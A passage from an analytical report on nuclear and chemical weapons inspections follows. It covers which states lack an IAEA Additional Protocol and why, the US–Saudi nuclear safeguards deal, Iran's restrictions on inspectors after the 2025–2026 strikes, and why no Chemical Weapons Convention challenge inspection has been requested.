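If the laboratories find only traces that match the reactor's declared work, the agency can close the question. If they find undeclared highly enriched uranium, the agency has to ask where it came from. The uranium could have arrived on second-hand equipment, so one particle does not prove that the state enriched uranium in that building. The agency has 60 days to tell the state what its inspectors did, and must report the results within 30 days of establishing them. It can then ask for documents or further visits, and take the matter to its Board if the answers are still unsatisfactory.

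A clean result settles the question about the building. The agency bases its yearly conclusion about the whole country on many such checks, along with the state's accounts, satellite images and trade records.

### Who is still outside

The IAEA counted 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the other six were India and the five nuclear-weapon states. The Arms Control Association (2026) gave the same total on 1 September 2026.

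Adoption has slowed. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) puts the number of states with both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at 134 at the end of 2022, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* puts it at 137 at the end of 2024. According to the IAEA, only Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined them in the first half of 2025.

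The agency counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements, not including North Korea, so 44 were still without a protocol in mid-2025. Most of them have little to inspect:

- Argentina, Brazil and Iran have both power reactors and enrichment plants.
- Belarus has power reactors, and Egypt is building some.
- Algeria, Malaysia and Syria have research reactors, and Saudi Arabia has built one but not fuelled it.
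- The remaining 35 have no working reactor. Many are small island states.

The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that eleven of the 44 had signed a protocol but not brought it into force, including Algeria, Belarus, Malaysia, Kiribati, Laos and Zambia. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 to 2021. The Board approved a text for Sri Lanka in 2018, but the government had not signed it by the end of 2024.

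A long delay does not necessarily mean reluctance to admit inspectors. The Philippines signed in 1997 and took until 2010 to bring its protocol into force. Thailand took twelve years, and the United States took more than ten although it had pushed for the protocol. More than thirty other states brought theirs into force on the day they signed. South Africa, which had two working power reactors and a former weapons programme, did so in 2002.

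Small states have a reasonable complaint about the administrative burden. They have to draft a law, set up an office, collect information and answer the agency's letters, all to report that they have almost nothing to declare. Many of them already have a small quantities protocol, which suspends much of the ordinary safeguards procedure for countries with very little nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, by contrast, adds to a state's duties. According to the IAEA, its Board decided in 2005 that the original version of the small quantities protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system. The agency no longer draws conclusions about states that keep that version, and fifteen still had it at the end of 2024.

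Palau, the Marshall Islands and São Tomé and Príncipe all brought Additional Protocols into force on the day they signed, so even very small governments can bear the burden of adopting one. That burden explains why small states give it low priority, but it is a poor explanation for the delay in Belarus, which signed in 2005 and has since opened two large reactors.

### Brazil and Argentina

Cost is a weaker explanation for Brazil and Argentina, which both have large nuclear industries and decades of experience with inspectors. Under military governments in the 1970s and 1980s, each developed enrichment outside international inspection and was suspicious of the other. In 1991, under civilian governments, they agreed to inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. Under a further agreement, in force since 1994, the IAEA works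 alongside ABACC but has to reach its own conclusions.

Argentina and Brazil argue that this arrangement already gives a lot of assurance, because each has experts from a rival country in its plants who know the technology and have good reason to watch closely. But ABACC mainly checks the accounts of declared material, as the IAEA did in Iraq. It doesn't give IAEA inspectors the protocol's rights to visit a centrifuge workshop or take samples at an undeclared place.

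Brazil's best-known dispute with inspectors concerned its enrichment plant at Resende. In 2004, when IAEA inspectors wanted to see the plant's centrifuges, which the navy had developed, Brazil kept them behind panels. It said it was protecting its own technology from industrial espionage. Some outside analysts wondered whether the panels hid a copied European design. Late that year Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges and check the uranium that went in and out, while the centrifuges stayed covered.

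The dispute over Resende was about duties Brazil already had, though it is often cited as a reason for Brazil's refusal of the Additional Protocol. Inspectors had to verify a declared enrichment plant with or without the protocol. The settlement also suggests that Brazil could protect a secret design and still satisfy the agency. The protocol would add access to the places where Brazil makes its centrifuges. Brazil may sincerely fear that visitors would learn more in a workshop full of parts than in a hall of covered machines. Managed access applies there too, but Brazil would have to trust it in advance.

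Brazil's navy is also developing a reactor for a submarine, which gives the country another set of secrets to protect. Comprehensive agreements allow special arrangements for nuclear material used in naval propulsion, because navies do not want foreign inspectors on board, and Brazil has been discussing its arrangements with the IAEA. An Additional Protocol is compatible in principle with having nuclear-powered submarines, because Australia plans to acquire them and has had a protocol in force since 1997. But Australia will receive sealed reactors from its allies, while Brazil is building its own reactor and making its own fuel, so Brazil would have more workshops and laboratories to declare.

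Brazil's *National Strategy of Defense* (2008) gives a different reason. It says Brazil would accept no additions to the NPT that widened its restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress in disarming. If Brazil means this, its centrifuge and submarine secrets cannot be the whole explanation, and it would stay outside the protocol even if managed access protected those secrets perfectly.

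Argentina has generally seemed more willing than Brazil to sign the Additional Protocol, but reluctant to sign alone and unsettle a system that depends on equal treatment. It was still not on the IAEA's list at the end of 2024.

Argentina and Brazil have faced few consequences for not joining the protocol. The United States concluded nuclear cooperation agreements with both that did not require it, according to the Arms Control Association, although Washington still encourages them to join. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members sell nuclear technology, made the protocol a condition for exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. (Reprocessing separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.) The group's guidelines are not binding, and they make an exception for states with a regional accounting system, such as Argentina and Brazil.

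### Egypt and Israel

Egypt objects to the Additional Protocol because of Israel, which has never joined the NPT. Governments and experts widely believe that Israel has nuclear weapons, which it neither confirms nor denies. Egypt joined the treaty in 1981 and accepted comprehensive safeguards, but it says it will take on no new nuclear duties while Israel stays outside.

Egypt also wants to keep some leverage. When the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, they adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Egypt sees little progress towards that and regards signing the protocol as a concession that would bring it nothing in return.

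Egypt's complaint is about reciprocity, and it does not fit neatly under secrecy, cheating or sovereignty. Egypt could refuse even if it believed that inspectors would keep every secret and catch every cheat. This reason is credible because Egypt has also stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention and linked that decision to Israel's nuclear status.

Egypt's objection that Israel remains outside the NPT is credible but not compelling. Jordan, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Iraq, Libya and Morocco are in the same position with respect to Israel, and all have protocols in force. Israel's position also doesn't make Egypt's own programme easier to verify. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear material and experiments, and Egypt then corrected its reports. Those were old research activities and do not show that Egypt wanted a bomb, but wider declarations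 are meant to reveal such omissions.

Egypt has kept its position on the Additional Protocol without much harm to its energy plans. Russia is building four power reactors at El Dabaa even though Egypt has no Additional Protocol in force.

### The weapon states' own exemptions

Brazil's demand for disarmament reflects a wider complaint that the protocol deepens an inequality already in the NPT. All five nuclear-weapon states have protocols, but they chose what to include. The American version excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance" and to places or information connected with them. The Chinese and Russian versions are much narrower and deal mostly with nuclear trade and cooperation with other countries.

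A Brazilian official can fairly point out that Brazil's navy would have to rely on managed access while the US Navy could keep inspectors out. The exemption also weakens the claim that managed access is good enough for sensitive sites, since the United States pressed hardest for the protocol but was unwilling to rely on managed access at its own military sites.

Supporters reply that the protocol is meant to find hidden weapons programmes in states that promised not to have any, whereas the United States openly has nuclear weapons. Inspections of its civilian plants can spread the burden more fairly, and its export reports can help the agency spot a buyer with a secret programme, but full access to its military laboratories would not serve the protocol's purpose.

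That is a good reply on detection, but it offers little on fairness, because non-nuclear-weapon states also accepted the NPT in return for a promise that the nuclear-weapon states would negotiate disarmament in good faith. Refusing the protocol has not visibly sped up disarmament. It has given the refusing states something to withhold, and they may not expect it to achieve more than that.

The two sides also disagree about the protocol's legal standing. IAEA member states have repeatedly described joining as each state's sovereign decision, and many non-aligned countries insist on distinguishing legal duties from voluntary steps. The European Union urges all remaining states to join "without further delay". In a June 2025 statement reproduced by Polit-X (2025), it calls protocols "indispensable" for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities. Both positions can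 be right, because a state may be free to refuse a protocol that the agency needs in order to confirm that the state's declaration is complete.

### The US–Saudi agreement

For years the United States tried to use nuclear trade to bring Saudi Arabia into the protocol. American companies need a government-to-government agreement, called a 123 agreement after a section of US law, before they can sell reactors and other major nuclear items abroad. Talks on a Saudi agreement ran for more than a decade. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the resulting deal, says they stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also calls these points key obstacles.

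Washington then dropped both demands. US law requires the president to explain to Congress why a new nuclear agreement leaves out the protocol, and Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* reports that the administration gave Congress that explanation in November 2025. The two energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, along with a separate safeguards text that the IAEA would carry out. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) quotes the energy secretary as saying the agreements uphold "the highest standards" of nonproliferation.

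The safeguards text borrows heavily from the Additional Protocol but applies it to fewer places.

| | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi safeguards text |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | The whole country | "Covered sites", where US–Saudi nuclear activities take place |
| Notice | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on site | The same |
| Ten-year nuclear plans | Required | Required |
| Uranium mining | Declared and open to visits | Apparently left out if Saudi Arabia does it alone |
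| A question about an undeclared place | Inspectors can ask to take samples there | Saudi Arabia and the United States consult the agency, with no apparent right of entry |

Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, as calling the protocol the "ideal setup" in September but saying that, for enrichment and other sensitive activities, the agency's powers would be "very, very similar". In November he called the result "very satisfactory", while accepting that the protocol "provides more access". According to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*, diplomats said the IAEA's Board approved the text that month. The newspaper also notes that Grossi was running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States at least not to oppose him, which is a reason to treat his praise with some caution.

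His comparison is fair for the covered sites, but it hardly applies to the rest of the country, where the protocol was supposed to make the difference. Inspectors at a Saudi site that hosts American technology could ask to see the building next door, which would solve the Tuwaitha problem but not the Tarmiya problem of undeclared sites elsewhere.

Saudi Arabia accepted two-hour notice, descriptions of its buildings and environmental sampling in the agreement, so it evidently tolerates short-notice inspection as such. But it has avoided giving inspectors a right to look for undeclared activity elsewhere. The Arms Control Association complains that the US government's own assessment does not adequately explain why Saudi Arabia refuses the protocol.

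One possible reason is that Saudi Arabia wants to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". But this motive is inferred from his threat. The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT promises, and Coe and Vaynman's model gives a general reason not to treat a refusal as proof of a hidden programme. Riyadh may also have waited for better terms, which it got.

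Saudi Arabia has been slow to accept ordinary safeguards too. It kept its exemption under the original small quantities protocol until 2024, although the IAEA had repeatedly asked it to change and an Argentine company had built it a research reactor. It then gave up the exemption and came under the full procedure of its comprehensive agreement.

In early December 2026 the agreement was close to taking effect. Congress had until 13 December to reject it, according to Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), and a vote to do so looked unlikely to succeed. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reports that the missing Additional Protocol was the sceptics' main concern, and that some Republicans shared it. President Trump had also said that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia recognising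 Israel, but Arms Control Association analysts note that the text contains no such condition.

The Arms Control Association says the agreement departs from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines because it could lead to American enrichment technology in a country without the protocol. But the guidelines allow a state to apply "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA until it has a protocol, and Washington could say that the text approved in November qualifies. Other suppliers could then use the same argument for their own customers.

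The narrower coverage would matter most if Saudi Arabia later enriched uranium without the United States. The agreement provides for a two-year study of enrichment in the kingdom. If the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia could still go ahead alone or with another partner after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026). An enrichment plant built this way would still fall under Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA would inspect it once it was declared, but the extra access in the US–Saudi text would probably not apply.

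## Iran and the fear that inspections help an attacker

Iran has twice applied the Additional Protocol and then stopped, without ever bringing it into force. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants in 2025 and attacked again in 2026, it has also kept inspectors out of nearly every site covered by its ordinary safeguards agreement. Iranian officials argue that what inspectors learn could help someone bomb the country again. This is a more serious secrecy objection than Brazil's, which was about protecting a centrifuge design.

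### What inspectors could see before the strikes

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement dates from 1974. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the country was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors later found years of undeclared work, including experiments in the 1990s to separate plutonium at a laboratory in Tehran.

Iran signed the protocol in December 2003 and, without ratifying it, applied it until February 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran stopped when the agency's Board reported the country to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities.

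Iran applied the protocol again from January 2016 under a nuclear deal that limited its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Iran defends that decision in a reply to the IAEA, published in Tabnak's *توضیح تفصیلی رضا نجفی درباره اجرای پادمان در ایران*, saying that it kept its commitments for a year after the Americans left and could not be expected to continue voluntary measures alone.

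| Period | What inspectors could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Declared plants, centrifuge workshops and, on request, other places | Places that nobody had identified |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Declared plants | Workshops and undeclared places, unless Iran agreed |
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared plants, workshops and, on request, other places | Places that nobody had identified |
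| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared plants | Workshops and undeclared places, with some exceptions at first |

The protocol made a practical difference in Iran, which was applying it when inspectors visited the three undeclared places where they found uranium particles. Iran says it has never had undeclared nuclear material.

The IAEA's monitoring in Iran shrank gradually after February 2021. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reports that Iran agreed that year to prolong some monitoring, and Western governments dropped a planned rebuke. But Crisis Group reported that Grossi, the IAEA's head, soon warned the Board that the agency was losing "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of what Iran had.

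Inspectors still regularly visited the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and could measure the uranium there, but they could no longer count the centrifuges that Iran was making elsewhere. If Iran had built a secret plant, inspectors could not have detected it by noticing that centrifuges were missing.

### The strikes and the uranium nobody can account for

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material broke its safeguards agreement. Iran had just told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day and continued until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

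Some inspections then resumed. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return to all the declared sites, including the bombed ones. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites by November. But Iran had not let them into the bombed plants, and it cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding more information.

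Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power plant.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the first attack began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. Grossi has said the 60 percent material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. According to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026), guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. By November 2026 the agency had not checked it for 17 months.

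The agency cannot say where the uranium is, how much is left, whether Iran is still enriching or exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. None of this shows that Iran has moved material towards a weapon. But the long dispute had mostly been about whether Iran had declared everything, and now the agency also cannot confirm that the uranium Iran did declare is still in peaceful use.

### The Board's resolutions and the November 2026 meeting

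In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand information and access again. In September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against both resolutions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes.

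When the Board met again in November, Grossi repeated that the agency could not conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use. Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Iran's ally Hezbollah, reported in *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said his government would weigh each inspection request according to security conditions. He also claimed that Iran had a legal right to suspend safeguards, which he said it had not yet used.

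Iran, China and Russia told the same meeting that full inspections could resume only once the fighting had ended and all threats had stopped. They also wanted "convincing guarantees" against further attacks, as translated in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*.

### Does inspection data help with targeting?

The best-documented disclosure came in a confidential report that the IAEA sent to its member states on 27 February 2026, the day before the attack began. Reuters saw the report and revealed that Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium underground at Isfahan. The agency had not previously reported where Iran kept such material, according to the Reuters story in The Financial Express, *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*.

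Iran later accused the IAEA of exposing "highly confidential information" about Iranian stockpiles without Iran's consent, in a reply quoted in Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects IAEA Calls to Resume Nuclear Inspections*. The complaint has some basis. In November 2025 the IAEA's Board had asked Grossi to report the locations of Iran's uranium, and one of the four governments that drafted the request was the United States, which had bombed Iran five months earlier. Inspectors need to know where the uranium is to account for it, but they do not have to share the locations with every member state.

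The timing does not show that the report guided the attack. Two governments are unlikely to have planned a joint air campaign in a day, and the IAEA's June 2026 list of damage to nuclear sites does not include the Isfahan tunnels. The agency had also seen regular traffic at the tunnel entrance in commercial satellite images, which other governments could buy. But those images could not show what was inside, so the report did add information.

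Intelligence services already knew where the main targets of the June 2025 attacks were. Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002. American, British and French leaders revealed the Fordow plant in 2009, before any inspector had entered it.

The new Isfahan plant is a more informative case because inspectors have never visited it. Iran says it was attacked too. Diplomats suspect the plant is in the tunnel complex, according to a Reuters report cited in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss 2026). The IAEA did not know the exact location, so it could not have revealed it to the attackers. If Iran is right, they either had their own information or hit the plant while bombing something larger.

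Inspectors can still know things that satellites cannot show, such as the layout of an underground hall or which room holds the uranium. An attacker could use those details to decide where to aim. Iran's worry is therefore plausible, but that is not evidence that anyone passed such details on. At the November meeting, Najafi raised the possibility as a question, citing American threats and rewards for information.

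The United States had recently offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Iran said the offer could tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering", and Grossi answered that they would try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The CIA's involvement with UN inspections in Iraq makes this fear more reasonable, but the fear is not evidence that inspectors have leaked information.

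Inspections are probably more dangerous to Iran now than they were before the first attack. Kurir's *RUSIJA, KINA I IRAN TRAŽE* reports that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claims the United States and Israel want inspectors in the bombed plants so that they can assess the damage. Whatever the motive, an inspector's finding that a centrifuge hall had survived would show an attacker that there was still a target to bomb.

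The uranium's current location would be even more useful to an attacker, because Iran can move it by truck. Gokmen (2026) quotes President Trump saying in April, "they'll either give it to us or we'll take it". In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the same amount of openness now gives Iran's enemies a larger military advantage.

Iran also complains that the Board's findings give attackers political cover. In Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, foreign minister Abbas Araghchi points out that an attack came less than a day after the Board's June 2025 resolution. A finding of non-compliance can make an attack easier to justify even if inspectors reveal nothing about the target. But the Board could avoid that risk only by keeping quiet about violations, which would defeat the purpose of inspections.

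### The case against Iran's refusal

Fear of air strikes cannot explain all of Iran's record. The Board found Iran in non-compliance before the first air strikes, for failures going back to 2019. Iran says it dropped the protocol in 2021 because the other side had broken the nuclear deal. The IAEA and Western governments also believe that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT that has produced uranium enriched to 60 percent.

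Iran had a better safety argument for the bombed plants. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025) said that the plants were probably contaminated and that even Iranian technicians could not work there safely. Iran has asked the IAEA to write rules for inspecting a site after a military attack, a situation the agency has never faced.

But physical danger does not explain all the refusals. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, so that nobody would have to visit the plant, but Iran did not agree. Iran could reasonably have feared that the drawings would reveal the plant's location. That concern hardly applies to the Tehran Research Reactor, whose address is public and which the June 2025 strikes left undamaged. Inspectors could not get in there either, according to the agency's November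 report, published in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت درباره برنامه* (2026).

Meanwhile, Iran kept Bushehr open to inspectors, although it had reported attacks on the site in March and April. Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so inspectors learn little there that an attacker would want to know. A government might behave this way because it feared giving away targets, because it was hiding something, or because it was withholding its most valuable access to win concessions.

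There is good evidence that Iran is at least partly bargaining. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In a memorandum signed on 17 June 2026, he and Trump had agreed that a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Iran was evidently willing to let inspectors near its most sensitive material if it got enough in return. But the deal might also have removed the threat of attack, so it is hard to separate bargaining from fear that inspections would help an attacker.

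Iran and the IAEA disagree about whether war legally excuses a state from inspection. The IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". Iran replies that the agreement has no rules for wartime, and that its drafters foresaw that a war could leave it legally in force but not in practice. Iran also says the agency itself stopped work when the bombing started.

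Iran's argument is persuasive for the weeks of bombing, when nobody could have inspected anything safely. It is weaker for the months after the ceasefire of April 2026, especially where the agency wanted written reports rather than visits. If a threat of attack were enough to suspend inspections, a state with many enemies could refuse them almost indefinitely, and such states are often the ones others most want to inspect. But the IAEA cannot protect a state that complies, even though Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

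### Does shutting out inspectors invite attack?

The opposite lesson is that a state that blocks inspectors leaves its enemies to assume the worst, as Iraq did before 2003. The attack of February 2026 also fits this view. By then Iran had kept inspectors away from its enriched uranium for eight months, and Trump had long said he wanted to stop it from building a bomb.

Inspections did not protect Iran from attack in June 2025. Inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day, and the bombing began on the day they were due at a new plant. But the attack doesn't show whether full openness would have protected Iran, because Iran had not applied the Additional Protocol for four years and the IAEA Board had just found it in violation of its safeguards obligations.

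Iran was most open to inspection between 2016 and 2021, and neither the United States nor Israel bombed its nuclear plants in those years. The inspections may be part of the reason, but for much of that time Iran also kept to strict limits on enrichment, which gave its enemies less reason to attack.

Inspectors' findings seem to matter as much as whether a state lets them in. Before June 2025, inspectors had measured nearly all of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, so Israel and the United States did not have to guess whether it existed. Accurate reports of such a stockpile can alarm a rival as easily as reassure it. Secrecy has not made Iran safe either, because its enemies must now consider that the uranium could be on its way to a hidden enrichment plant.

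Iran wants guarantees against attack before it reopens its sites, but only the governments that might attack can give them, and those governments want the uranium accounted for. Grossi has proposed "technical and gradual measures" and a return to the Cairo agreement. One such measure could be for inspectors to confirm the amount of uranium to the Board while the agency kept the location secret. The Board would have to withdraw its request for locations, and Iran would have to trust that no inspector was working for a government that might attack.

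## Why no state has ever requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

Iran's dispute with the IAEA is about inspections that a state refuses, but under the chemical weapons treaty no state even asks for a challenge inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recorded no request in the first five years after the treaty took effect in 1997. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called such a request "uncharted territory", and none was publicly known by December 2026.

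Governments did suspect violations in that time. The United States accused Iran of breaking the treaty, Syria's air force dropped chlorine and nerve agent on its own people, and Britain accused Russia of using Novichok nerve agents in an English city.

### From the request to the report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) gives every member the right to have an inspection carried out "anywhere without delay". Part X of the Verification Annex (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*) sets the timetable.

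Members are supposed to try talking before they request an inspection. A government that receives a formal question about its compliance has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the government that asked can ask the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, to press for a better one. None of this is compulsory, but experts at a workshop Tucker organised thought many governments would take a request without prior talks as a "slap in the face". They also recognised that talks would alert a violator to remove evidence.

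The accuser sends its request to the Council and to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff. The request names the state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule that may have been broken and the information behind the suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of proof. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the accused must be told. It may also propose an observer to accompany the inspectors. The accused may refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

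The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A member that stays away in effect helps the inspection go ahead. The workshop judged a successful block extremely unlikely.

For a site that the accused state has never declared, the rest of the timetable looks like this:

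| Latest time | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors land | The accused state has the request and knows which site it concerns |
| 12 hours after they land | The state has begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The state has accepted the accuser's perimeter or proposed its own |
| 36 hours after | The state has brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
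| 108 hours after | The inspectors have access inside the accuser's perimeter |
| 84 hours after access begins | The inspection is over, unless the state agrees to extend it |

A state that uses all the time the rules allow can keep inspectors out of the buildings for five days after it learns which site they want to see. Access is faster at declared sites, where inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and, at most of these sites, the briefing before they go in can last no more than three hours.

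Much of the delay comes from arguing over the perimeter. If the accuser draws its line around one building in a large factory complex, the accused state may propose a line around the whole complex, as long as it takes in the first line and stays reasonably close to it. A wider line keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait, but it also gives a cheat more places to hide things. If the two sides have not agreed after 72 hours at the site, the accused state's line becomes final, so it can get the perimeter it proposed by waiting.

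Meanwhile, the inspectors can photograph and log the traffic at the exits, inspect departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil and wipe samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. But they may not search people or private cars on the way out. In one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, so the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and trucks carrying drums.

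Managed access also allows the state to restrict what inspectors see inside the site. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, limit laboratory tests to chemicals on the treaty's lists, and open a random selection of rooms instead of all of them. In exceptional cases, it may let in only one inspector. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the accusation, and it may not use secrecy to hide a violation.

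The inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. A draft of the final report follows within 20 days of the inspection, and the accused state can ask the OPCW to keep unrelated secrets out of it. All members receive the final version, which also assesses how far the state cooperated. The Council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser found to have abused that right may have to pay part of the cost.

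### How the right to inspect anywhere acquired its limits

In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush took an American draft treaty to the disarmament talks in Geneva. It would have opened government sites to inspection at short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union rejected this, then surprised Washington in 1987 by accepting compulsory challenge inspections.

American agencies now had to think seriously about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites, much as they did in the missile talks of the same years. In 1991 the United States joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing a weaker form of challenge inspection, which gave the inspected state more time and more ways to limit access. The treaty kept most of this proposal. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) records the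 Clinton administration's view that the final rules "largely" reflected what the United States had proposed.

Washington had wanted a stronger right in one respect, which was that other governments could not block an American request. It argued that managed access was enough protection against malicious requests. Other countries wanted some kind of filter, and the three-quarters vote was the compromise. The committee concluded that the United States "simply cannot rely upon" the Council to stop an unjustified request to inspect an American site.

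The committee discussed this conflict under the heading "Intrusiveness versus Secrecy" and had evidence of what inspectors could learn. In one American experiment, a team collected samples only outside a plant that made rocket propellant, yet analysis revealed classified ingredients, including the chemicals that control how fast the fuel burns. During a 1990 trial inspection of a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana, a company engineer who did not know the plant joined the team with orders to spy. He worked out some of the production process by looking around and reading records.

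The administration replied that the Luling test was unrealistic, because the engineer had two and a half days to spy, no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues. It also said that managed access now dealt with most of the weaknesses these studies had found. That is a fair answer for the inside of a plant, but it works less well for samples taken outside the perimeter, which the treaty explicitly allows. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected some secrets to be lost through such samples.

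The committee also heard that inspections might expose these American secrets without catching violators elsewhere. US intelligence agencies had little confidence that they could detect banned production, and warned that a violator could thwart a challenge inspection through the permitted delays and managed access. The committee observed that these loopholes largely reflected America's own competing interests. The agencies still called the treaty a "net plus" because it would give them information they could not otherwise get, and the committee did not conclude that the treaty was worthless.

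Congress then added limits of its own. The draft bill the committee reviewed in 1994 would have prevented courts from stopping an inspection the treaty authorised, but the law Congress passed in 1998 lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the United States. If the owner of a private site objects, officials need a criminal search warrant, and Tucker notes that a site with three unwilling owners would need three warrants.

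American law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection. That is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which requires each member to allow the inspection and lets it protect secrets only through how it grants access. No president has had to use this power against a challenge inspection, but a government that received an American request for one could cite the law in reply.

### What the rehearsals found

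By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had staged trial challenge inspections, usually with about ten inspectors. The US Defense Department's inspection agency had run 35 full mock inspections by 1994.

British and American officials came away with different attitudes to access. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". American officials had told the Senate committee that access to parts of certain facilities "would be unacceptable". The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because "some form of access" could mean one inspector looking in from a doorway. But Britain also has nuclear weapons to protect, so its confidence suggests that preparation can protect much of what a state would otherwise protect by refusing access.

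In the British trials, inspectors grew suspicious when the hosts were too helpful, and felt that they were being led. In one exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had secret orders to gather intelligence. To protect their secrets, the hosts shut him in a small room for the whole inspection. He responded by calling a press conference to denounce them for concealing information, which made an innocent site look guilty.

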